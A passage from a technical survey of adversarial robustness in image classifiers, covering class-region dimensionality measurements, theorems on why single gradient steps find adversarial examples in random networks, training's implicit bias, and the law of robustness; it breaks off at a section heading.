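Both predictions held. The participation ratio, averaged over classes, fell from about 3,000 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, for which the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 150. The squared distance that the search travelled from static to the region rose from almost zero to about 600. Searches for trucks that started from photographs of other classes travelled slightly shorter distances, which closely tracked those from static. A smaller set of results on ImageNet showed the same trends.

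Even in the most robust networks, the region assigned to each class contains far more than photographs, and most samples from these regions still look like static. The exceptions come from classes whose regions have unusually low dimension, as measured by the participation ratio. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the horse, dog and deer classes were recognisable, and the ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, samples from the dog and horse classes were recognisable, with ratios of 307 and 289.

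The samples' main directions of variation also differ from those of photographs. For the most robust networks, the overlap is only slightly greater than it would be for random directions. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, while in static they are equally strong. Samples from robust networks fall between the two.

One network in the study doesn't fit the hypothesis well. It has 43% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples are recognisable. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its regions remain almost as high-dimensional as a standard network's.

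### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

The search starts from uniform static, which already has the highest possible participation ratio, and stops as soon as the network is confident enough. A standard network reaches that confidence after only a tiny change, so its samples are still nearly the original static. The variances support this, since they cluster tightly around 0.1 for standard CIFAR-10 networks, and uniform static has a variance of $1/12$, or about 0.083, in every direction.

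We can check the ImageNet figure in the same way. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio depends on the number of samples. For $N$ samples of pure static, it is about $d/(1+d/N)$. With a million samples and $d = 150{,}528$, that is about 131,000. Salvatore and colleagues report a value very close to this for the ResNet-50, so their measurement can't distinguish that network's region from pure static.

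Starting the searches from a different kind of image could give a very different dimension for the same region. Plain gradient ascent is deterministic, so its samples have no more degrees of freedom than the images it starts from. If every search began from an image of one uniform colour, which has only three degrees of freedom, both estimates would be far lower. The reported estimates therefore describe only the part of the region that gradient ascent reaches from static.

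This also means the two predictions are hardly separate tests. A short search leaves the static almost intact, so the distance is small and the dimension is high. Longer searches overwrite more of the static, which increases the distance and usually lowers the dimension.

For robust networks, the search also overstates the distance. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is at a squared distance of about 450 from random static, so if the network labels even one such photograph with over 90% confidence, that photograph is closer to the static than the samples at 600.

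For a standard network, almost any image of static is very close to separate images that the network confidently classifies as a cat, a truck and a frog. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks assign exponentially many images to a concept that people would not, which they call "exponential misalignment". This inference about volume is weaker than the finding about distance, because a region could come close to every point and still have a very small volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes, so the ten regions are disjoint and their volumes add up to at most the volume of the cube, even though each region has a participation ratio of about 3,000.

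### Measurements that start from photographs

Two other studies avoid the problem of starting from static. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image of one class, picked a random subspace through it, and searched only that subspace for an image that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% probability. Two flat subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $d$. So if the search needs $m$ dimensions to succeed reliably, the region of images assigned to the target class has an effective dimension of about $d - m$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, where $d = 3{,}072$, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so all ten regions have an effective dimension above 3,000.

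So the high dimension does not come only from starting at static. But the search doesn't limit the length of the change, so we can learn little about distance from this measure. A linear classifier with two classes would score 3,071 however far away its boundary was, because almost any line through the image crosses a flat boundary somewhere.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from images to the decision boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Along random mixtures of these directions, the boundary was usually not much farther away than along the directions themselves. The changes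 were still hard to see at the 50th direction for a standard network, but became noticeable at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, and the training method affected both distance and flatness much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

These results support the geometric picture near real photographs, but only in the directions where the boundary is closest. Fifty directions are also few compared with the input's 3,072 dimensions, so they don't establish the dimension of the whole region.

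### Whether low dimension is necessary for robustness

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until their regions are about as low-dimensional as the sets of images that people recognise. A robust network's regions can't be low-dimensional in the strict sense. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, note that a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the data, and this set has all $d$ dimensions even if the data lie on a thin surface. The set's participation ratio can still be low, because the ratio gives little weight to directions in which the set is thin. Adding random changes of up to 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph would barely raise the ratio of about 10.

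The figures for photographs also understate the range of images people recognise. Suppose we shrink every ImageNet photograph of a class to 112 × 112 pixels and surround it with static to fill the 224 × 224 frame. People would still recognise the object, but the participation ratio of the collection would be roughly 500 instead of 20. This is far below 130,000, but the size of the gap depends on which recognisable images we include.

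Robustness also doesn't require low-dimensional regions in general. If one colour value were 1 in every photograph of a dog and 0 in every photograph of a cat, a classifier that read only that value would be robust, but it would assign half of the cube to each class, and each half has a participation ratio of about 3,071. Real photographs contain no such marker, and every robust classifier of them may need low-dimensional regions, but the results from the 18 networks don't prove this.

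Reducing the dimension of a network's class regions doesn't necessarily make it robust. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels, which learn nothing useful about new images, have lower-dimensional regions than ordinary networks. Across many models, higher dimension went with better accuracy under Gaussian noise and 15 kinds of image corruption, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found that it went with less robustness to attacks. The two results needn't conflict, because they concern different measures of dimension and different kinds of robustness.

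Adversarial training may be a simpler explanation for the correlation across the 18 networks. It penalises confident answers that a small change can produce, so it should both push the boundary away from photographs and make the search from static longer. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional regions. A test of whether dimension itself matters would have to lower it without using adversarial examples and check whether robust accuracy rises.

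Confidence could also account for part of the trend. Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same constant greater than 1 leaves its labels and robust accuracy unchanged, but it lowers the network's confidence and can shrink or empty the 90% region. Robust networks tend to be less confident. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks have 60% to 70% confidence on correctly labelled images, compared with 85% or more for many standard networks. The confidence threshold for the ImageNet regions was 80%, so a typical photograph that a robust network labels correctly is outside the network's region for that class.

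Salvatore and colleagues present adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They suggest that ensuring good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be even harder. They also suggest that, for any given next word, there are probably exponentially many meaningless strings that would make a language model predict it. Their experiments cover only image classifiers and CLIP, so the claim about language models is a conjecture.

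## Why one gradient step finds the harmful direction

A theorem can prove that almost every input has an error nearby without giving any way to find it. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that the isoperimetric arguments therefore don't explain why the fast gradient sign method often finds an error using a single gradient. The clearest explanation comes from networks with random weights and depends on how large the network's output is compared with its gradient.

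### A random linear function

Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and the input has norm $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size.

The output is a sum of $d$ terms. The term $w_i x_i$ has variance $x_i^2/d$, and these variances add up to 1, so the output is typically about 1 in size. The gradient of $f$ is $w$. Its $d$ squared coordinates average $1/d$, so its length is also about 1. A step along the gradient, in whichever direction brings the output towards zero, flips the sign once it is longer than

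$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} \approx 1.$$

Because the output is normally distributed, a step of length 1 is enough for 68% of random weight vectors, a step of length 2 for 95%, and a step of length 3 for 99.7%. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of length 1 is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10-sized input and 0.26% of the length of a 224 × 224 photograph.

The output is small because a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the attacker only has to cancel the input's component along that vector, which has length about 1.

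### Following the gradient through a network

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. They assume that each layer has a vanishing fraction of the units in the layer before it. For any fixed input, the attacker can then flip the sign of the output by moving the input a distance of at most about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows.

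The attacker in this theorem uses gradient flow, a continuous path that always follows the current gradient. The output changes along the path at a rate equal to the gradient's length, so the attack works even if the gradient changes direction, as long as it never becomes short. The shrinking layers keep it from becoming short. A random matrix that maps many values to far fewer can produce every direction in the smaller space, and it still can if we delete a fixed share of its columns. A small change to the input switches off only a few of the active ReLU units, so enough stay active in every layer to pass the gradient on.

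Since the randomness is in the weights, the result holds for any distribution of inputs. It even covers tasks that have a robust classifier, whereas the theorems about every classifier can't cover such tasks.

### One step instead of a path

A single gradient step works reliably only if the gradient at the starting point gives a good estimate of the output at the end of the step. For example, the function $1 + 0.1\sin(10t)$ has a value and slope of 1 at $t = 0$. Its tangent line there reaches zero at $t = -1$, but the function never falls below 0.9.

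Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, bound the error of this prediction. Suppose that a step along the gradient would change the output by η if the function were linear. The actual output then differs from $f(x) + \eta$ by at most

$$|\eta| \cdot \sup_{\|\delta\|_2 \le |\eta|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

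An attacker who aims to change the output from $f(x)$ to $-f(x)$ chooses $\eta = -2f(x)$. The output is sure to change sign if, everywhere within reach of the step, the gradient differs from the gradient at $x$ by less than half that gradient's length.

They apply this to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \psi(w_j \cdot x),$$

where ψ is the activation function, each $a_j$ is randomly 1 or −1, and the weights in each $w_j$ have variance $1/d$. Each unit's input $w_j \cdot x$ is about 1 in size. The random signs make the sum grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so the output is about 1 after the division. The gradient is a similar sum of vectors $w_j$, each about 1 long, and also has a length of about 1. With ReLU units, half of which are off, both numbers are about 0.7, so the ratio is the same as for a linear function.

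The gradient stays nearly constant because a short step barely affects any single unit. A step of length 1 in a given direction changes each unit's input by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a unit's input crosses zero, and for $d = 3{,}072$ such a step makes about 0.6% of the units cross.

However, the gradient depends on the weights, unlike a direction fixed in advance, so it might line up with unusually many units. Bubeck and colleagues rule this out by proving that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction at once. Their proof covers all the directions with a fine grid, which is why the network can't be too wide. With smooth activations, the width may be anything that grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. With ReLU units, it must be between about $d\log^2 d$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. The step then has a constant length, without the logarithmic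 factor in Daniely and Schacham's result.

Experiments on random networks measured the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the sign of the network's output when the input was moved by that amount. In networks with one hidden layer, and with the input dimension $d$ and the layer width $m$ both above 50, a multiple in this range flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples. The multiple and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $m$ grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones needed larger $d$ and $m$ before every sample flipped.

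Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU units, the direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$ works for all inputs, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at the input. At a typical input, about half of the terms in this sum also appear in the gradient, so the two directions are about 45 degrees apart. A step along the sum therefore needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step to have the same effect.

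### More layers and wider layers

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers no longer need to get narrower, as long as the width of each is at most polynomial in the width of any other. The relative size of the change is again of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the constant grows exponentially with depth.

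The proof splits the change in the gradient into one part for each layer and shows that every part is small. It must again cover all short changes with a grid. After a narrow layer, all possible changes lie in a low-dimensional space, so a much smaller grid is enough. The narrowest layer up to a given point, called a bottleneck, therefore determines how tightly the proof can bound the changes in the layers after it.

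The theorem is purely asymptotic. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least $(C\ell \log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. Even with $C = 1$ and a single hidden layer, every layer would need more than $10^{780}$ units. The evidence for networks of realistic size comes from experiments by Bubeck and colleagues.

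Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random ReLU network can be nearly constant when its depth grows polynomially with $d$. Each random ReLU layer shrinks the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and about 60 degrees apart after two. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction and the output has the same sign for all of them, so no small change can flip that sign.

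Montanari and Wu point out that this counterexample works only because the network gives nearly every input the same sign. If a network gives each sign to a substantial fraction of the sphere, isoperimetry guarantees that adversarial examples exist at any depth. A single gradient step might still miss them, because the function becomes rougher with depth.

Their own theorem removes the upper limit on width for networks of fixed depth and allows almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. The relative size of the change still shrinks to zero, at a rate arbitrarily close to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The earlier limits on width had left open whether very wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes (a standard model of random functions), were more robust.

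The new step in the proof is to check only the gradient direction instead of all directions. The output at $x$ depends on the first-layer weights only through the units' inputs $w_j \cdot x$. Once we fix those inputs, the parts of the weights perpendicular to $x$ are still random and independent of them. The gradient is therefore almost a fresh random vector, and Montanari and Wu can work out how the output changes along it. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, their limiting formula gives the same probability of a sign flip as for the random linear function, so a step of length 2 flips the output's sign about 95% of the time.

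The length of $x$ matters for some activations. If units respond only when their inputs exceed 1, and $x$ is much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, nearly all the units are off and a small change to $x$ does nothing.

### Convolutional networks

These theorems concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers this case with a much simpler argument. Applying the same rotation to the $c$ channels at every position of an input gives another input, and if the first layer is random, the network's output has the same distribution for both. If all the activations are odd functions, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output, so the output is positive for half of the rotated inputs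 and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The later layers can have any weights, width and depth. A second theorem covers random ReLU networks of fixed depth.

For odd activations and even $c$, some change of at most $\tau/\sqrt{c-2}$ times the input's length flips the sign with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. The bound on the change is smaller if the positions differ. With 110 channels and many unrelated positions, a change of about 10% of the input's length is enough for 95% of networks.

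A colour photograph has three channels, and with $c = 3$ the formula gives a change longer than the photograph. The theorem therefore has little bearing on networks that take ordinary images as input. It extends the existence results to new designs, but because it gives no method for finding the change, it doesn't explain why one gradient step succeeds.

### What training settles on

The random-weight theorems show only that a small change alters the prediction, because the sign of an untrained network's output has no meaning. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can lead to the same fragility even when a robust network exists. The proof applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another and fall into two classes of comparable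 size.

Take $n = 100$ exactly perpendicular inputs in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, 50 in each class. A robust network can give each input its own hidden unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit off for all the others. Flipping the label of any training input then takes a change longer than $\sqrt{d}/4$, or about 14. A second network has only two hidden units, one that responds to the sum of the 50 positive inputs and one that responds to the sum of the 50 negative ones. It also classifies all 100 inputs correctly, but much smaller changes bring them to the decision boundary. Let $z$ be the vector of length $\sqrt{d/n}$, about 5.5, that points from the negative sum to the positive one. Subtracting $z$ from any positive input, or adding it to any negative one, brings that input to the boundary.

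Gradient training prefers networks like the second one because their weights are smaller. As Lyu and Li (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, training favours a large margin, which is the smallest correct score relative to the size of the weights. More precisely, if gradient flow with a standard loss classifies all the training data correctly, the direction of the parameter vector θ approaches a KKT point of the problem

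$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution. In the example, the sum of squared parameters is about 200 for the robust network and 0.5 for the two-unit network.

For a linear classifier without a threshold, maximising this margin also maximises the distance to the boundary. In a network with a hidden layer, a large margin still guarantees some robustness, but a network can also be robust with a small one. If the training scores are ±1, no change to a training input smaller than 2 divided by the sum of squared parameters can alter its classification. This bound is 3.9 for the two-unit network, close to the true distance of 5.5, but only 0.01 for the robust network, which withstands changes of 14. The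 second bound is so low because the sum includes every unit's parameters, although only one unit is active near each training input.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile if

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(q+1)},$$

where $q$ is the largest absolute inner product between two training inputs. A single vector $z$, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, then flips the label of every training input when the attacker adds or subtracts it. The width and the initial weights make no difference. The vector is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so it depends only on the training data and fools every such network trained on them.

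This helps explain why one change can fool many networks, but it doesn't explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. If all the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the sums of the two halves are nearly perpendicular too. The harmful direction could carry over only if the classes had different averages and both halves shared those averages.

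The condition on $n$ is strict. For random inputs it allows about 8 examples at $d = 3{,}072$ and about 40 at $d = 150{,}528$, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition by limiting only the number of examples that lie exactly on the margin, so the full dataset can have any size. They also report experiments in which the same vector changed the labels of almost all examples in datasets much larger than the input dimension.

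*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) studies clustered data, on which gradient flow finds networks that classify new inputs well but are less robust than they could be. If the clusters are tight and their centres perpendicular, the arithmetic above holds with the number of clusters $K$ in place of $n$, so the harmful change has length $\sqrt{d/K}$, however many examples each cluster holds. With one cluster per class, that length is half the distance between the centres, and no classifier could be more robust. The fragility appears only when each class consists of many unrelated clusters that share the same hidden units.

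### Directions the data never use

Training can also make a network fragile by leaving part of its weights unchanged. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace with far fewer than $d$ dimensions. Each training step changes a unit's first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, so the change also lies in the subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value, and it has no effect on the network's output for any training input.

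Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed that two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace have large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. If the first-layer weights start with variance $1/d$, the perpendicular part of each weight vector has length nearly 1. If the output weights also stay near their initial size, the gradient in these directions is about as large as in an untrained network. A perpendicular change of length about 4 can then flip the sign of a score of 3, even if every training input is far from the other class within the subspace.

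This account suggests two remedies. Starting training with smaller weights makes the leftover gradient smaller. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes the perpendicular parts because the training data does not restore them.

Neither remedy is likely to be enough for photographs, because they vary at least slightly in every direction and don't lie in a linear subspace. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors on the sphere their data lay on, so unused directions can't be the only source of fragility.

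### Changing what training prefers

A different activation function can make training more likely to find robust solutions. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), Min and Vidal proved that with polynomial ReLU units, gradient flow on clustered data finds networks with a constant certified radius. A polynomial ReLU raises the unit's response to a power. A unit whose weights point between many clusters therefore responds only weakly to each, which reduces the advantage of sharing one unit among several clusters.

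Results about margins also depend on details of the data. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) studies leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. If the data are symmetric and a linear function can separate them, gradient flow finds the largest possible margin. But adding just three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier with a smaller margin.

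All these results describe the limit of endless training, and a network in use may be far from it, since the weights may grow only logarithmically with training time. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* warns that methods designed to speed up convergence in linear models can overshoot in non-linear ones.

### How far this reaches towards deep trained networks

We can compare trained networks with the random linear function, whose average distance to a sign change is about $0.8\,\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the formula gives 0.43. The average attack length for Sutton and colleagues' ordinary networks for birds and cats was 0.37. MNIST digits have a length of about 9.4, so the formula gives 0.27, but the ordinary network that Gilmer and colleagues tested had a mean distance of 1.3. Daniely and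 Schacham got a similar result with networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd digits from even ones. When digits were scaled to length 28, most of the 1,000 they attacked had an adversarial example a few units away.

Other networks are more fragile than a random function. For the Wide ResNet that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi tested on generated CIFAR-10 images, a change of 0.0002 times an image's length was enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images, compared with about 0.006 for a random linear function. The agreement for birds and cats may therefore be a coincidence. Training changes both the output and the gradient, and no theorem about random weights predicts how their ratio changes.

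The near-constant gradient probably carries over better to ordinary trained networks, since one-step attacks also work well on many of them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of random networks, and the theorems about two-layer networks don't settle this for deep ones.

A nearly linear network can still be robust, but its gradient must be small relative to its output. Bartlett and colleagues cite one training method that keeps networks nearly linear and makes them resist one-step attacks. A network can also resist a single step because its gradient changes quickly, but this protection is weaker. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained only against one-step attacks often withstand them but fail when the attacker takes several steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

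## The law of robustness: why a smooth fit needs many parameters

A small Lipschitz constant prevents small input changes from altering a network's clear predictions, but a network that must also fit noisy training data may not be able to keep the constant small. According to the law of robustness, a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ or more. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit requires about $nd$.

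### A conjecture about two-layer networks

The idea began with networks that have one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1, each with a random label of 1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least $c\sqrt{n/m}$, where $c$ is a fixed number.

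Smooth functions that fit such data exist. In high dimensions the points are all at least 1 apart, so some function with a slope of at most 2 passes through every label. The conjecture is that small networks can't represent such a function. About $n/d$ hidden units are enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt{d}$. The network needs about one unit per example to bring the constant down to a value that doesn't grow with $d$.

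With one unit per example, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x - 0.9).$$

Each unit responds only in a small cap around its own training point, and the slope on the sphere never exceeds 10. If the conjecture is right, no smooth network can be much smaller than this lookup table. For networks of intermediate size, Bubeck and colleagues assign each unit a group of examples with the same label. This gives a Lipschitz constant of about $(n/m)\log d$, which falls as units are added but is larger than the conjectured lower bound.

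They proved the conjecture when $n$ is about as large as $d$, and for some networks with polynomial activations. In the general case, they proved a similar limit on the product of the norms of the two layers' weights. That product is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, since large weights can cancel.

They also trained ReLU networks to memorise random labels and recorded the largest gradient among those at 1,000 random points. This maximum grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n/m}$. With 10,000 examples and dimensions from 10 to 5,000, it stayed about constant when $m = n$ and grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ when $m = 10n/d$. Random points can easily miss the steepest part of a function, just as random noise misses adversarial examples, so the experiment is better evidence that the small networks were rough than that the large ones were smooth.

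### The general theorem

A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, so $\sqrt{n/m}$ is the same as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the law in this second form for almost any family of models, including deep networks. They make these assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and smooth functions of the input are nearly constant. For every bounded $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, and every $t \ge 0$,
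$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$
This is a form of concentration of measure. A Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$ per coordinate satisfies it with $c = 1$. The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions, for instance one per class.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1, and the input doesn't fully determine them. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label for a given input, and it must be above zero.
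- Each model has $p$ real parameters of bounded size. Moving the parameters by some distance changes the output, at any input, by at most $J$ times that distance.
- The mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \Delta$, for some $\Delta > 0$. The model has therefore fitted part of the noise.

With high probability, every model in the family that fits this well then satisfies

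$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{c}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log(1+60WJ/\Delta) + \log(4/\delta)}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed number, $W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter vectors and δ is the chance that the statement fails. If $W$ and $J$ are at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, the logarithms are small and the limit is essentially $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The theorem also requires $d$ to be large compared with $cL^2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, but one can drop this condition by giving up a factor of σ.

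The noise is essential because without it, the true labelling could be a smooth function with few parameters, and a small model could fit the data perfectly. For real images, Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the difficult part of the task, such as the digits that a good model still gets wrong, as noise.

### The proof in four steps

Let $g(x)$ be the average label for input $x$, and write each label as $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where $z_i$ is the noise. The training error is then

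$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 \;+\; \frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i \big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

With enough examples, the first term is close to $\sigma^2$ and the average of $z_i g(x_i)$ is close to zero. The last term can't be negative. So the error can fall to $\sigma^2 - \Delta$ only if the model's outputs correlate with the noise:

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i) \ge \frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

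A smooth function fixed before anyone draws the data almost never achieves this. By the first assumption, its values stay within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of their average, so it is too flat to follow noise that changes sign from one example to the next. Its average correlation with the noise over $n$ examples is typically about $L/\sqrt{nd}$, or about 1 in 12,000 for $L = 1$ and the size of CIFAR-10. The chance that this correlation reaches the required level is at most about $e^{-\Delta^2 nd/L^2}$, up to a constant in the exponent. These estimates omit the product of the function's average value and the average noise, which is small for all functions at once.

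Now take a finite family of $N$ such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most $N$ times the chance for a single one. With Δ held fixed, this is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. A fit therefore requires

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{\log N}}.$$

A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but a finite grid of them is enough for the argument. Because the parameters are bounded and small changes to them barely change the function, every network in the family is close to one on a grid of at most $(1+60WJ/\Delta)^p$ settings. Replacing a network with its neighbour on the grid raises the training error by at most $\Delta/2$. The logarithm of the grid's size is at most $p\log(1+60WJ/\Delta)$, and substituting this for $\log N$ gives the theorem.

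If the inputs come from a mixture, a function may have a different average on each component, so the proof handles the components separately. This covers data like the two concentric spheres, where each sphere is concentrated but their union is not. The proof then requires the number of examples to grow with the number of components.

### The size of the limit for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we drop constants and logarithms, the law gives a lower limit of about 12 for a model with 1 million parameters and about 4 for one with 10 million. The limit falls to 1 at about 150 million parameters.

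These figures show how the limit scales and shouldn't be taken as its proven size. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with explicit constants, which he didn't try to optimise. Its limit is

$$\frac{\Delta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}, \qquad Q = p\log\frac{48WJ}{\Delta} + \log\frac{16}{\delta}.$$

For 1 million parameters, the proven limit is at most about 0.012, even with Δ = 1 and $c = 1$. Two points that are 1.4 apart and have opposite labels already force a slope of 1.4, so the limit adds nothing for a model of this size.

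Using all 3,072 dimensions also overstates the number of parameters required, because the limit depends on $d/c$. If we scale the inputs to a total variance of 1, the first assumption implies that the variance along any direction is at most $4c/d$. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of about 10, so at least a tenth of their variance lies along one direction. If each class is one component of the mixture, $d/c$ is therefore at most about 40. With constants dropped, the law would then require at most about 2 million parameters for a Lipschitz constant of 1, rather than 150 million. Bubeck and Sellke also expect an effective dimension to replace the number of pixels, and they use one in speculative estimates for MNIST and ImageNet.

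### A function that reaches the limit

The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ can't be improved for random points on a sphere, because Bubeck and Sellke construct functions that reach it. One such function has a bump at each training point that equals the label at the centre and falls to zero at a radius of 0.5. The points are at least 1 apart, so the bumps don't overlap, and their slope needn't exceed about 2. Storing the position and label of every point takes $n(d+1)$ parameters.

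To use fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto a fixed subspace of dimension $p/n$. This shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor. With 10 million parameters and 50,000 points, the subspace has 200 dimensions and the bumps are about four times as steep, as in the example above. The construction works for $p$ between about $n$ (ignoring logarithmic factors) and $nd$.

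The bump function fits the training labels as smoothly as its size allows, but it is useless as a classifier because its score is zero at almost every new input.

### Depth and distillation

In a network with $D$ layers, a change to one weight can grow as it passes through the other layers, so $J$ may be exponential in $D$, and the limit becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. This formula gives a lower limit for deep networks than for wide ones with the same number of parameters. But if the product of the layers' norms is at most $B$ (counting any norm below 1 as 1), Bubeck and Sellke can replace $D$ by $\log B$. For the AlexNet bound of nearly 800,000 mentioned earlier, $\log B$ is about 14, which lowers the limit by a factor of less than 4. For depth to lower the limit much further, a network would need both a huge product of norms and a small Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no such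 example.

Distillation, which trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate it, can't get around the law because the theorem holds for every setting of the small network's parameters at once, however they were found. The large network might also choose which connections the small one keeps. If it keeps $s$ weights out of $p$, there are at most $p^s$ ways to choose them, so the proof needs only an extra $s\log p$ instead of a much larger parameter count. For a million weights chosen from a billion, this lowers the limit by a factor of less than 2.5 when $WJ$ is at least 1. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) refined the count for sparse networks by including how much information about the data the choice of connections contains.

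### Why the weights have to be bounded

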